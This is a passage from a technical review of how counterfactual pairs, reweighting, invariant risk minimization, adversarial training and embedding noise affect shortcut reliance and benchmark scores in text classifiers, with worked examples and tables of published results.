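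The best predictor weights each cue by the logarithm of its odds of being right. The weights are log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the core cue and log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 for the shortcut. When the cues disagree, the shortcut outweighs the core cue, so the predictor always follows the shortcut. Its accuracy is 90%, 50% and 10% in the three environments. Adding edited copies, each with the label of the original example, changes the result as follows.

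| Training texts | Shortcut agrees with label | Accuracy, training environment | Accuracy, neutral | Accuracy, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Originals and copies with the shortcut flipped | 50% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Originals and copies with an unrelated synonym changed | 90% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Worst-case copies only | 0% | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Originals and worst-case copies in equal numbers | 45% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

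If every training text gets a copy with the shortcut flipped and the label unchanged, the shortcut matches the label only half the time. It then carries no information about the label, so the predictor has to use the core cue. Copies that only change an unrelated synonym leave the shortcut as useful as before, no matter how many the program makes.

Unlike flipped copies, worst-case copies made by attacking a model that follows the shortcut set the shortcut to the wrong answer in every text. A model trained only on those copies learns that the shortcut is always wrong, so it fails in the original training environment. If the copies are mixed with an equal number of originals, the shortcut agrees with the label in (90% + 0%)/2 = 45% of texts. Its weight is then −0.20, which is too small to overrule the core cue, but the model would still use the reversed shortcut to answer a text with no core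 cue.

The proportions do not have to be exact. The core cue outweighs the shortcut as long as the shortcut's agreement stays between 20% and 80%, which allows from one worst-case copy per eight originals to three and a half copies per original. If A2T's edits could flip the shortcut, its target of one copy per five originals would be enough, giving 75% agreement. Some flips can also fail. If the editing program flips the shortcut in a share *q* of the copies and leaves it unchanged in the rest, agreement in an equal mix is 90% − 40% × *q*, which drops below 80% once *q* exceeds a quarter.

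### How good the copies have to be

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the second row of the table. In its setting, each caregiver writes clinical notes in their own style and sees a different mix of patients. The proof assumes that only the link between caregiver and diagnosis changes between environments, and that the clinical content can be recovered from a note in any style. Under these assumptions, the best classifier for data in which caregiver and diagnosis are independent has the lowest possible worst-case error over all such environments, and its accuracy is the same in each. Training on every note rewritten in every caregiver's style, with the diagnosis unchanged, is meant to produce that classifier.

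For imperfect rewrites they derive a bound. With probability at least 1 − *δ*,

error with the link broken ≤ error on the augmented data + √(log(1/*δ*)/*N*) + *D* + *c*.

*N* is the number of original notes. *D* is the average distance between the distribution of the rewrites and that of the notes each caregiver would have written. The last term, *c*, is the extra error of the best classifier for the rewrites, compared with the best classifier for real notes. Both *D* and *c* are zero when the rewrites are perfect. *N* counts only originals because the rewrites add no new patients, only information about which differences between notes are matters of style.

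Reweighting is a simpler remedy because it needs no rewritten texts. It gives more weight to training texts on which the shortcut is wrong, until shortcut and label are independent. In the worked example, each of those texts gets a weight of 5 and the others get 0.56, so a tenth of the data carries half the total weight. With unlimited data, reweighting produces the same classifier as training on pairs. With a strong shortcut and a small dataset, however, the result depends heavily on a few unusual texts, a problem that rewritten copies avoid if they are accurate.

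In the experiments, copies aimed at the shortcut did better than copies that were not. Feder and colleagues trained classifiers on one collection of hospital records and tested them on records from elsewhere. For recognising clinical conditions, counterfactual copies raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. These copies were mostly numerical representations of notes rather than edited text. The main method used similar patients to estimate how a different caregiver would have changed a note's representation. Extra examples from a language model without that guidance slightly improved results on familiar records, but on new ones they did worse than every method designed for changing environments.

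A second experiment used short restaurant reviews, selected so that mentioning food correlated with the rating. Ordinary training scored 64% when that correlation changed. Reweighting raised the score to 68%, and rewriting reviews to change how much they mention food raised it to 75%. Unguided rewrites lowered it from 64% to 62%. On the original data, without the added correlation, the targeted rewrites lowered the score from 85% to 84%, and the unguided ones lowered it by five points.

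In simulations with a strong correlation, rewrites that moved the shortcut only about a fifth of the way to its intended value still worked better than reweighting. As in the worked example, partial edits help if they move the right feature.

### One pair for each spurious feature

Bai, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *From Invariant Representations to Invariant Data*, ask how many pairs a model needs. Their method, noisy counterfactual matching, applies to a linear model, which predicts from a weighted sum *θ*ᵀ*x* of features. Two members of a pair, *x* and *x′*, get the same output exactly when

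*θ*ᵀ(*x* − *x′*) = 0.

The method minimises the ordinary training loss while keeping the weights perpendicular to the difference between the two members of each pair.

Suppose a record has three features: a clinical finding, a letterhead and a date format. A pair that differs only in the letterhead has the difference (0, 1, 0), which forces the letterhead's weight to zero. A pair that differs in both letterhead and date format has the difference (0, 1, 1), which forces only the sum of their weights to zero. The model could still weight one at 2 and the other at −2, and it would fail at a hospital that used hospital A's letterhead with hospital B's date format. Adding the first pair forces both weights to zero. Repeating the letterhead swap adds no further constraint, but each new linearly independent difference removes one direction in which the weights can point, so *k* spurious features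 need *k* ideal pairs.

Real pairs also have unintended differences. If someone editing the letterhead also slightly changed the clinical finding, the difference might be (0.1, 1, 0). The constraint would then give the letterhead −0.1 times the weight of the finding, so the model would still rely on it slightly. Many noisy pairs together can force all the weights to zero, because their accidental differences point in every direction. Bai and colleagues therefore use singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the differences vary most, and constrain the weights only along the top *r* of them.

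For logistic regression, a linear model for classification, they prove that

test loss ≤ training loss + ‖*θ*‖ [ 2√*λ*₁ ‖*ε*‖/(*σ*ₛ − *σ*ₛ₊₁) + √*λ*ₛ₊₁ ].

Here *λ*₁ measures the test environment's shift along the spurious direction that changes most, ‖*ε*‖ is the size of the noise in the pairs, and *s* is the smaller of *r* and the number of spurious features. The gap *σ*ₛ − *σ*ₛ₊₁ is large when the ideal differences clearly cover *s* directions. The final term measures the shift in spurious directions that the constraint leaves free. With no pairs, the bracket becomes √*λ*₁, so the bound for ordinary training grows with the shift. With perfect pairs that cover every spurious feature, the bracket is zero and the test loss cannot exceed the training loss. Setting *r* too high also makes the final term vanish, but can force the model to ignore core cues, which raises the training loss.

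The proof assumes that environments differ only in features that do not cause the label, directly or indirectly, and that the noise is small compared with the gap. In simulations with 20 spurious features, 20 perfect pairs brought accuracy to the level of a model trained on the test environment, which matched the count. Small amounts of noise did not reduce accuracy, but larger amounts did.

In the other experiments, which used images, Bai and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a pre-trained image model whose parameters they left fixed. In ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits, colour predicts the label better than shape does in training, but the relation between colour and label reverses in the test. Ordinary training scored 85.2% on familiar data and 9.3% on the test. Matching with clean pairs scored 74.0% on familiar data and 69.3% on the test, which resembles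 the change in the worked example from 90 and 10 to 80 and 80. Matching with random pairs of images scored only 17.6% on the test.

The gain was smaller on Waterbirds, where photographs show land birds mostly against land and water birds mostly against water. Accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background rose from 78.1% to 81.2%, but with random pairs it fell to 26.9%. Matching on arbitrary differences can therefore be much worse than no matching. These experiments did not test text, but by the counting argument, even a large set of synonym pairs may achieve little, because the pairs constrain the model only along directions in which synonyms differ, and a letterhead may lie in none of them.

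### When adversarial training strengthens a shortcut

The attacker in the worked example could flip the shortcut at will and could not touch the core cue. An attacker with a limited budget that can alter every feature produces a different result. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, analysed this case for linear regression, in which a weighted sum of features predicts a number. Only the core features determine the outcome, but the spurious ones correlate with them. The attacker adds a shift of size at most *ε* to the features, and training minimises the average of

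(|*Y* − *θ*ᵀ*X*| + *ε*‖*θ*‖_q)².

The first term is the ordinary prediction error, and the second is the largest change in the prediction that the attacker can cause. Adversarial training of a linear model therefore amounts to adding a penalty on the size of the weights. The penalty's measure of size, shown by the subscript *q*, depends on the measure used to limit the attacker's shift.

Suppose two features always have the same value, so a weight of 1 on the first gives the same predictions as 0.5 on each. The table shows how splitting the weight changes the penalty.

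| Limit on the attacker | What training penalises | Penalty before and after splitting | When reliance on spurious features rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ₁: the sum of all changes | The largest weight | 1 → 0.5 | As the attacker's budget grows |
| ℓ₂: the length of the shift | The root of the summed squares of the weights | 1 → 0.71 | As the attacker's budget grows |
| ℓ∞: the largest single change | The sum of the weights' absolute values | 1 → 1 | When spurious features have a larger scale than core ones |

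Under the first two limits, a model that also uses a spurious feature forces the attacker to split its budget. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the attacker can change every feature by the full amount, so using the spurious feature helps only if its values are larger. If they are three times as large as the core feature's, a weight one-third the size gives the same prediction and cuts the attacker's largest effect to a third. Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. Under an ℓ₁ limit with a large budget, the weights became nearly equal across all features, which would put about 60% of the squared weight on the spurious ones. Models that used the spurious features also lost more accuracy once the correlations broke.

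Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 image classifiers adversarially trained on ImageNet photographs, covering two network sizes, the ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ limits, and five budgets for each limit. One test replaced an object's background with one from another picture of the same class or from a random class, and measured reliance on backgrounds as the difference in accuracy between the two versions. This difference was larger than after ordinary training in nine of the ten ℓ₂ models but only five of the ten ℓ∞ models. For the larger network with the highest ℓ₂ budget, random backgrounds cut accuracy by 18.9% in relative terms, compared with 9.7% after ordinary training. On Waterbirds, all ten ℓ₂ models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had larger accuracy gaps between usual and unusual backgrounds than the ordinary models did.

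Adversarial training had also made the classifiers less accurate overall. The larger network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1% at the highest ℓ₂ budget, and a less accurate model might do worse on any unfamiliar picture. Two other test sets make that explanation less likely. Blur and noise, which damage objects and backgrounds alike, reduced accuracy roughly in proportion to each model's ordinary accuracy. Photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions reduced the adversarially trained models' accuracy by more than that proportion.

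A follow-up by Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, suggests that the harm depends on the data as well as the norm. They studied classification with one core and one spurious feature, and varied how strongly the spurious feature correlated with the label and how separable each feature was (how clearly its values divided into two groups). To keep the mathematics tractable, they trained one classifier on clean data, used it to perturb the data once, and trained a second classifier on the result.

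Both ℓ₂ and ℓ∞ perturbations reduced accuracy on balanced test data when the correlation was strong and the spurious feature was more separable than the core feature. Small ℓ∞ perturbations could raise accuracy when the correlation was moderate, or when it was strong but the core feature was more separable. Wang and colleagues found no consistent gain from ℓ₂ perturbations. Repeating the attack at every training step gave similar results. However, all the experiments used artificial data, and the theoretical maps used a very small perturbation budget of 0.01. The follow-up therefore narrows the conditions under which ℓ∞ perturbations are harmful, but it does not overturn the ℓ₂ result.

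### What carries over to words

FreeLB, the embedding-space method described earlier, limits the length of the shift, so its closest counterpart in this analysis is the ℓ₂ case. The theory gives reason to suspect that such training could make a model spread its reliance from clinical words to boilerplate. The model would be especially likely to rely on a long letterhead, because disguising it takes a longer shift. If hiding a one-word cue takes a shift of length 1, shifting each of twenty words by that amount takes a total length of √20, or about 4.5. But the theory cannot predict the size of this risk, because a language model recombines its embeddings through many nonlinear layers, and its core cues and shortcuts do not occupy separate coordinates. Moayeri and colleagues list such entanglement as a limitation of their analysis.

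Word substitution creates a related risk because it can alter clinical words but not a hospital's name. If some substitutions reverse the core cue while the program keeps the original label, the core cue looks less reliable in training than it really is, and the model can learn a shortcut that ordinary training would have avoided. For example, if the shortcut in the worked example agrees with the label only 75% of the time in training, ordinary training produces a model that follows the core cue and scores 80% in every environment. Now suppose one edited copy of each text is added, and 30% of the copies reverse the core cue by mistake while none changes the shortcut. The core cue then agrees with the label in 62% of the copies and 71% of the mixture. The shortcut still agrees in 75%, so the best predictor follows the shortcut instead. It scores 75% in the training environment, 50% in the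 neutral one and 25% if the shortcut's relation to the label reverses. The 30% is an invented figure, but the human study of labels described earlier found high error rates for several attacks.

### Environments instead of pairs

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) requires training data divided into labelled environments in which the shortcut's strength differs, but it does not require pairs. It tries to learn a representation of the text for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

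Suppose the worked example's training data comes from two websites, and the shortcut agrees with the label 85% of the time on one and 95% on the other. The best weight for the shortcut is 1.73 on the first site and 2.94 on the second, so no single weight is best on both. The core cue's best weight is 1.39 on both, so a representation that keeps only the core cue meets the requirement. If the shortcut agreed with the label 90% of the time on both sites, its best weight would also be the same on both, and IRM would not exclude it.

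The practical version minimises the sum over environments *e* of

*R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ*‖∇*R*ₑ(*w*·*Φ*)‖², with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

*R*ₑ is the average loss in environment *e*, *Φ* is the model, and *w* is a dummy multiplier on its outputs. If making the outputs slightly larger or smaller would reduce the loss in some environment, the gradient there is not zero and the training objective adds a penalty.

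Dranker, He and Belinkov, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t* (2021), tested IRM on inference tasks of increasing realism. The first was a toy task with strings of letters, in which an added letter predicted the label better than the real rule did. Ordinary training scored 85.3% on the training data and 0% once the shortcut reversed. IRM scored 75.4% on the training data and 100% after the reversal, as the theory predicts.

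They next put an artificial marker in front of the second sentence in SNLI pairs and trained BERT on two environments. The marker matched the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.

| How often the marker matches the label in the test | Ordinary training | IRM | Training without markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

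IRM recovered less than half of the accuracy lost because of the marker. The gain was small partly because BERT did not rely entirely on the marker under ordinary training, since the sentences themselves allowed about 90% accuracy and the marker only about 80%. In the toy task, Dranker and colleagues had added errors to the labels so that the shortcut would predict them better than the real rule.

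With naturally occurring shortcuts, the gains were smaller still. One shortcut relies on patterns in the second sentence alone, such as negation. IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1% on SNLI pairs where these patterns point to the wrong label, but lowered it from 97.4% to 91.4% where they point to the right label and from 84.5% to 82.6% where they point to neither. For the word-overlap shortcut in MNLI, IRM improved a combined measure of precision and recall from 62.7 to 64.1 on the misleading pairs, but the variation between training runs was larger than the gain. On HANS, the template-built test for the same shortcut, IRM did worse than ordinary training. In additional experiments with smaller training sets, accuracy fell to near chance in some runs.

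These experiments also qualify IRM's apparent advantage over pairs, which is that in principle a researcher need not know what the shortcut is, provided the environments differ in its strength. SNLI and MNLI came with no suitable division, so Dranker and colleagues trained a separate model that could see only the suspected shortcut, then divided the examples by whether that model was right. They had to name the shortcut first, as the designer of a targeted pair must, but they did not have to write a version of each text without it.

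### What the idealised models leave out

Each of these analyses assumes that the irrelevant factor is already known, but correlations alone are not enough to identify it. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, gives the example "the pizza was amazing" from a dataset whose reviewers like pizza. Both "pizza" and "amazing" correlate with positive reviews, but replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. A word can also matter without correlating with the label. If negation is equally common in positive and negative reviews, "isn't" doesn't predict the label by itself, but adding or removing it can reverse the sentiment. Choosing what to vary in a pair therefore requires knowledge of the task.

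The signature depends on the causal direction, but even that can be unclear. As Eisenstein notes, a writer may have had the label in mind before writing, which makes it a cause of the text, or an annotator may have assigned it after reading, which makes it an effect. A shortcut can also be relevant to the correct answer, unlike the one in the worked example. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that features that are spurious yet needed for the label are more common in language tasks.

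Linear models also take the features as given, whereas a neural network has to learn them and may learn the easy ones first. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) studies a task in which the core signal is whether two inputs match, so neither input is informative on its own. It proves that stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train a network, prioritizes the shortcut. Training the linear models above to the lowest loss gives equally good weights whatever the order of the examples, but in a network the order may matter. A2T trains on unedited text for a full epoch before it makes its first pair, and by then the model may already depend on a shortcut.

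## Scores on test data like the training data

Between 2016 and 2020, researchers used embedding-space adversarial training mainly to raise scores on standard benchmarks, where the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Newer models have long since surpassed those scores, but these results remain the main evidence on the first of the method's two aims.

Miyato and colleagues used an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. On IMDB, it misclassified 7.39% of the 25,000 test reviews after ordinary training and 6.21% after adversarial training. Virtual adversarial training, which also used 50,000 unlabelled reviews, cut the error to 5.91%. Error also fell on product reviews, news topics and Wikipedia categories. But on the short Rotten Tomatoes extracts, virtual adversarial training on its own raised the error from 17.9% to 19.1%. Miyato and colleagues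 suspected that the consistency loss on millions of unlabelled texts had outweighed the loss on a few thousand labelled ones, so training rewarded stable answers more than correct ones.

FreeLB applied the idea to pre-trained models in 2019 and raised BERT-base's overall GLUE score by 1.1 points. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) used the consistency loss that ALUM later adopted, and added a second penalty that keeps the model's outputs close to those of a running average of its earlier versions. SMART's largest gain was on RTE, an NLI dataset with only about 2,500 training pairs.

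ALUM moved adversarial training into pre-training. Liu and colleagues used it for the second half of BERT's million pre-training steps and compared the result with a BERT trained for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took about the same time. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages scored by overlap with the correct answer, standard BERT scored 88.5, the longer-trained BERT 89.6 and ALUM 90.8. Nearly half of ALUM's apparent gain over standard BERT therefore came from extra computing time. Extra training explained less of the gain for RoBERTa-large, where 100,000 more ordinary steps raised MNLI accuracy only from 90.2% to 90.3%, while the same number of ALUM steps raised it to 90.9%.

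| Method | Model | Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miyato and colleagues | LSTM | IMDB accuracy | 92.6% | 93.8% (virtual: 94.1%) |
| FreeLB | BERT-base | GLUE score | 78.3 | 79.4 |
| FreeLB | RoBERTa-large, seven models combined | GLUE score | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| SMART | BERT-base | MNLI accuracy | 84.5% | 85.6% |
| SMART | BERT-base | RTE accuracy | 63.5% | 71.2% |
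| SMART | RoBERTa-large | MNLI accuracy | 90.2% | 91.1% |
| ALUM | BERT-base | MNLI accuracy | 84.5% (longer training: 85.0%) | 85.8% |
| ALUM | RoBERTa-large | MNLI accuracy | 90.2% | 90.9% |

### Gains compared with random variation

The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of any new parameters, so two training runs that differ only in their seed can give different scores. Zhu and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large five times with each method. The table gives the median scores on five GLUE tasks and the standard deviation between runs.

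| Task | Training examples | Ordinary | FreeLB | Gain | Standard deviation, ordinary / FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 8,500 | 67.57 | 71.12 | 3.55 | 1.3 / 0.9 |
| RTE (NLI) | 2,500 | 85.61 | 88.13 | 2.52 | 1.7 / 1.2 |
| MRPC (are two sentences paraphrases?) | 3,700 | 90.69 | 91.42 | 0.73 | 0.5 / 0.7 |
| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 7,000 | 92.20 | 92.67 | 0.47 | 0.2 / 0.08 |
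| SST-2 (sentiment) | 67,000 | 96.56 | 96.79 | 0.23 | 0.3 / 0.2 |

The gains on CoLA and STS-B are more than twice the spread between ordinary runs. The RTE gain is probably real too, but five runs are too few to distinguish the MRPC and SST-2 gains from chance. Scores on small tasks like MRPC are noisy. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports fine-tuning BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, and the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 for BERT-large.

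Scores vary less across random seeds on large datasets. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. SMART's 85.6% and ALUM's 85.8% are above that range, so they are unlikely to be due to a lucky seed.

A weak baseline is a more serious concern. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, trained RoBERTa-large for longer and corrected a known flaw in how researchers used the optimiser. Without adversarial training, the model's median MNLI accuracy over ten runs rose from 90.2% to 90.8%, slightly above FreeLB's 90.6%.

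Jiang and colleagues' own breakdown also suggests that part of the gain depended little on adversarial examples. On RTE, BERT-base reached 70.8% with only the penalty that ties the model to its earlier versions, and 71.2% with only the adversarial penalty. Either penalty alone produced nearly all of the improvement over 63.5%. On MNLI, which has 393,000 training pairs, the adversarial penalty helped more. Accuracy was 85.4% with it alone and 84.8% with the other penalty alone.

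### A smoother loss around each training text

The usual explanation for the gains is that adversarial training smooths the loss around each training text. A model with millions of parameters can fit a small dataset by drawing a boundary that passes very close to individual examples, so it may misclassify a new text that differs only slightly from a training text. If the loss stays low throughout a small region around each example, the boundary can't pass through that region.

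For a short shift of length *ε*, the largest possible rise in the loss is about *ε*‖*g*‖, where *g* is the gradient with respect to the embeddings. Training on the worst shift therefore penalises steep slopes. Random noise penalises curvature instead, as a derivation in *PRISM* (2026) makes explicit. Add noise *n* with mean zero and variance *σ*² in every coordinate to an embedding *e*, and expand the loss to second order:

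average of *L*(*e* + *n*) ≈ *L*(*e*) + average of *g*ᵀ*n* + ½ average of *n*ᵀ*Hn* = *L*(*e*) + (*σ*²/2) tr(*H*).

The slope term averages to zero because the noise is as likely to point downhill as uphill. *H* is the matrix of second derivatives, and its trace tr(*H*) is the sum of the curvatures along each coordinate. If the loss curves upward around a training text, noise raises the average loss there, so training reduces that curvature.

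Miyato and colleagues argued that random noise is far weaker than adversarial perturbation because a random direction in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. An average IMDB review in their experiment had 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, for a total of 61,184 dimensions. To first order, a random shift typically changes the loss by only about 1/√61,184, or 1/247, as much as the worst shift of the same length. In their controls, adding noise to the labelled reviews cut the error only from 7.39% to 7.20%. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) reports the same ordering from a separate implementation, with an error of 6.74% for noise and 6.12% for adversarial training.

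With pre-trained transformers, the advantage mostly disappeared. Aghajanyan and colleagues kept SMART's consistency loss but replaced its search for the worst shift with a random shift. Their best run matched SMART's 91.1% on MNLI and scored 71.2 on CoLA, against 70.6 for SMART and 71.1 for FreeLB, with less computation. They compared the best of ten runs with published figures, one of them a median, so the results don't establish that noise is better, but they do suggest that the worst-case search is unnecessary for this purpose. Their explanation is that ordinary fine-tuning destroys useful features from pre-training. When they fine-tuned RoBERTa on sentiment, froze it and fitted a simple classifier on top for six other tasks, the version with ordinary fine-tuning did worst on all six.

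Zhu and colleagues tested the smoothness explanation directly. For each example that all their models classified correctly, they used 2,000 gradient steps to find the largest rise in loss within a small distance of it. The table shows the median rise, then the model's task score. "PGD" is projected gradient descent without FreeLB's changes.

| Task | Ordinary | PGD | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 0.00051; 86.69 | 0.00047; 87.41 | 0.00030; 89.21 |
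| CoLA | 0.00061; 69.91 | 0.01282; 70.84 | 0.00014; 71.40 |
| MRPC | 0.0102; 91.67 | 0.0057; 91.17 | 0.0036; 91.17 |

FreeLB gave the flattest loss on all three tasks, and on RTE the scores improve as the loss flattens. The other two tasks fit the explanation less well. On MRPC, both adversarial methods flattened the loss but scored half a point lower than ordinary training. On CoLA, the loss rose 21 times as much with PGD as with ordinary training, yet PGD scored higher. The typical rises are also tiny. From a loss near zero, a rise of 0.0005 lowers the probability of the correct label by about 0.05 percentage points. A few examples had far larger rises, which the medians don't reflect. Smoothing may well contribute to the gains, but these measurements don't show that it accounts for them.

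A model can become less sensitive to edits by losing its ability to do the task. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), fine-tuning the last four layers of an already trained model on pairs with misspelled characters improved the measure of noise resistance, but task accuracy fell to nearly 0%.

Smoothness also doesn't depend on whether a cue is core or spurious. Miyato and colleagues found that "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the ordinary model's embeddings, but fell to 19th place after adversarial training. This separation helps because a small shift can no longer turn praise into criticism. But the labels drive the separation, so adversarial training should equally separate the names of two hospitals if those names predict the diagnosis in the training data.

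### Why text models gained accuracy and image models lost it

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less accurate on clean pictures. Zhu and colleagues cite drops of up to 10% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and 15% on ImageNet. Liu and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why text was different. The first is that pre-training explains the difference. Theories of why robustness conflicts with accuracy mostly assume that a model learns only from labelled data, and some image researchers had also reduced the conflict by adding unlabelled data. The second is that shifts in embedding space may stay closer to realistic inputs than shifts in pixels do. Liu and colleagues tested neither hypothesis, and the second is hard to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' point that an embedding-space adversary can make changes no real text could produce.

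The size of the shift probably matters as well. Image researchers seeking a defence set a limit on it large enough to cover the attacks they expect. Miyato and colleagues instead tuned the limit on validation data, and Zhu and colleagues chose it separately for each GLUE task. Tuning for accuracy will rarely select a limit that badly damages it. Text researchers were also fine-tuning very large models on very small datasets, where almost any restraint on overfitting can help. The two fields' results may therefore differ as much because of how researchers used the method as because of any difference between words and pixels. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists the robustness–accuracy trade-off as a concern for adversarial training on text.

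### Harder tests in SMART and ALUM

Both studies also report scores on unfamiliar or deliberately difficult data. MNLI has a second test set from genres absent from the training data. SMART improved BERT-base by 1.6 points on that set, compared with 1.1 on familiar genres, and Jiang and colleagues took this as a sign that the method helps with changes of domain. But in every genre, crowdworkers wrote the second sentence of each pair to fit a requested label, so the shortcut of linking negation to "contradiction" probably works in both test sets.

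ANLI is a set of NLI examples that people wrote to fool the models of the time. SMART scored 57.1% on its test set and ALUM scored 57.0%. Liu and colleagues report that ALUM gained 7.3 points over RoBERTa-large, which they list at 49.7%. Jiang and colleagues list the same baseline at 53.7%, which would cut the gain to 3.3 points. Both models had also trained on ANLI examples, so the difficult test examples were still similar to their training data.

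Adversarial SQuAD comes closest to a shortcut test. It uses Jia and Liang's added sentences, such as the one about Jeff Dean and Champ Bowl XXXIV, which mislead a model that looks for the sentence sharing the most words with the question. In the harder of two versions, standard BERT scored 54.0, the longer-trained BERT 56.2 and ALUM 60.4. ALUM led the longer-trained model by 4.2 points, compared with 1.2 on ordinary SQuAD, so ALUM may have reduced the reliance on matching words. Most of the weakness remained, since ALUM scored about 30 points lower than on ordinary SQuAD, compared with about 33 for the longer-trained BERT. Neither study reports a score on HANS, which would have isolated the word-overlap shortcut in NLI.

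### Random noise in instruction tuning

Interest in embedding noise revived in 2023 with chat models. Jain, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *NEFTune*, added random noise to the embeddings at each step of instruction tuning, which trains a language model to respond helpfully using example requests and answers. They drew every number in the noise uniformly from −1 to 1 and multiplied it by *α*/√(*Ld*), where *L* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words), *d* is the number of dimensions per token and *α* sets the strength. The noise therefore shifts the embeddings by a total distance of about *α*/√3, however long the text is.

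The measure of quality was AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with those of an older OpenAI model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 won 29.79% of comparisons when tuned on the Alpaca dataset without noise and 64.69% when tuned with it. Averaged over four tuning datasets, noise raised the win rate from 57.71% to 72.80%. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

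Much of this gain depends on the judge. When ChatGPT judged the same two Alpaca models, the win rate rose from 48.26% to 62.55%, a gain of 14 points, compared with 35 when GPT-4 was the judge. The noise also made answers almost three times longer, from 375 to 1,062 characters on average, and AlpacaEval favors longer answers. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that style can have a large effect, with GPT-4's own win rate at 16.0% when it gave concise answers and 65.8% when it gave detailed ones. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) later introduced a version of the benchmark that corrects for length.

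Jain and colleagues tested whether longer answers alone could produce the same gain, using an older LLaMA model. Its win rate was 32.36% when trained without noise and 61.99% when trained with it. Asking the model trained without noise for a long and comprehensive answer raised its win rate to 48.01%. Preventing it from stopping early raised the rate to only 38.58%, although its answers were then slightly longer than the noise-trained model's. Length alone is therefore not enough, but padding is a poor substitute for the extra detail that a judge might reward. The researchers also judged 140 answer pairs themselves in a blind comparison. They preferred the noise-trained model 88 times and the ordinary one 30 times, with 22 draws, which is a win rate of 74.6% excluding draws. GPT-4 gave the noise-trained model 92.8% on the same kind of comparison. The researchers used a single seed and chose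 the noise level by its score on AlpacaEval.

The evidence on overfitting is more direct. The noise-trained model had a higher loss on its own training data, a slightly lower loss on a different instruction dataset, and copied fewer phrases from the training answers. It had learned less of Alpaca's particular wording and brevity, which made it somewhat less dependent on its source. Random noise also had a higher win rate (67.45%) than FreeLB (63.48%) or ordinary tuning (62.30%). Jain and colleagues say they have no conclusive explanation of why the method works.

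Later results have been more modest. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes adding noise to selected internal layers of Mistral-7B. Scores rose from 44.34 to 45.84 on a reasoning benchmark and from 11.46 to 14.42 on a test of following instructions, but each gain comes from a different noise setting, picked from many. *Instruction Finetuning DeepSeek-R1-8B Model Using LoRA and NEFTune* (2026) uses NEFTune noise as one part of training a model to find company names, dates and sums of money in 1,693 financial sentences. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) edited the text itself, and found in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* that tuning on instructions with shuffled or missing words sometimes improved performance.

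Gradient-chosen shifts are now used mostly for defence. For example, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, train models to resist harmful prompts. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition on judging logical form regardless of content. The entry tried FreeLB to improve quality, but its larger final model used a consistency penalty instead, because the penalty gave the same score of 57.53 and needed less compute. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) uses no training and appends random embeddings to a prompt when the model is answering, to get more varied reasoning.

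### Equal scores from different cues

Test data that resembles the training data contains the same shortcuts, so models with similar scores on it can perform very differently on other data. McCoy and colleagues' 100 copies of BERT all scored within 1.2 points of each other on MNLI, but their accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2% on HANS pairs that swap subject and object, like the one about the baker and the tailor. The 1.1-point gap between SMART and ordinary BERT on MNLI is about as large as the MNLI range among those copies.

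*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding about the same 100 models. Those that used sentence structure and those that treated a sentence as a bag of words ended up in separate basins, which are regions of low loss in the space of model parameters. Smoothing the loss around each training text makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the input, and a model in either basin could meet that condition.

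A gain in test score doesn't show whether a model relies less on the shortcut. In the worked example with an 80% core cue and a 90% shortcut, suppose a model follows the shortcut in 80% of the texts where the two cues disagree and the core cue in the rest. Suppose overfitting also flips 5% of its answers at random. If adversarial training reduces these random flips, the score can rise whether reliance on the shortcut falls, stays the same or increases.

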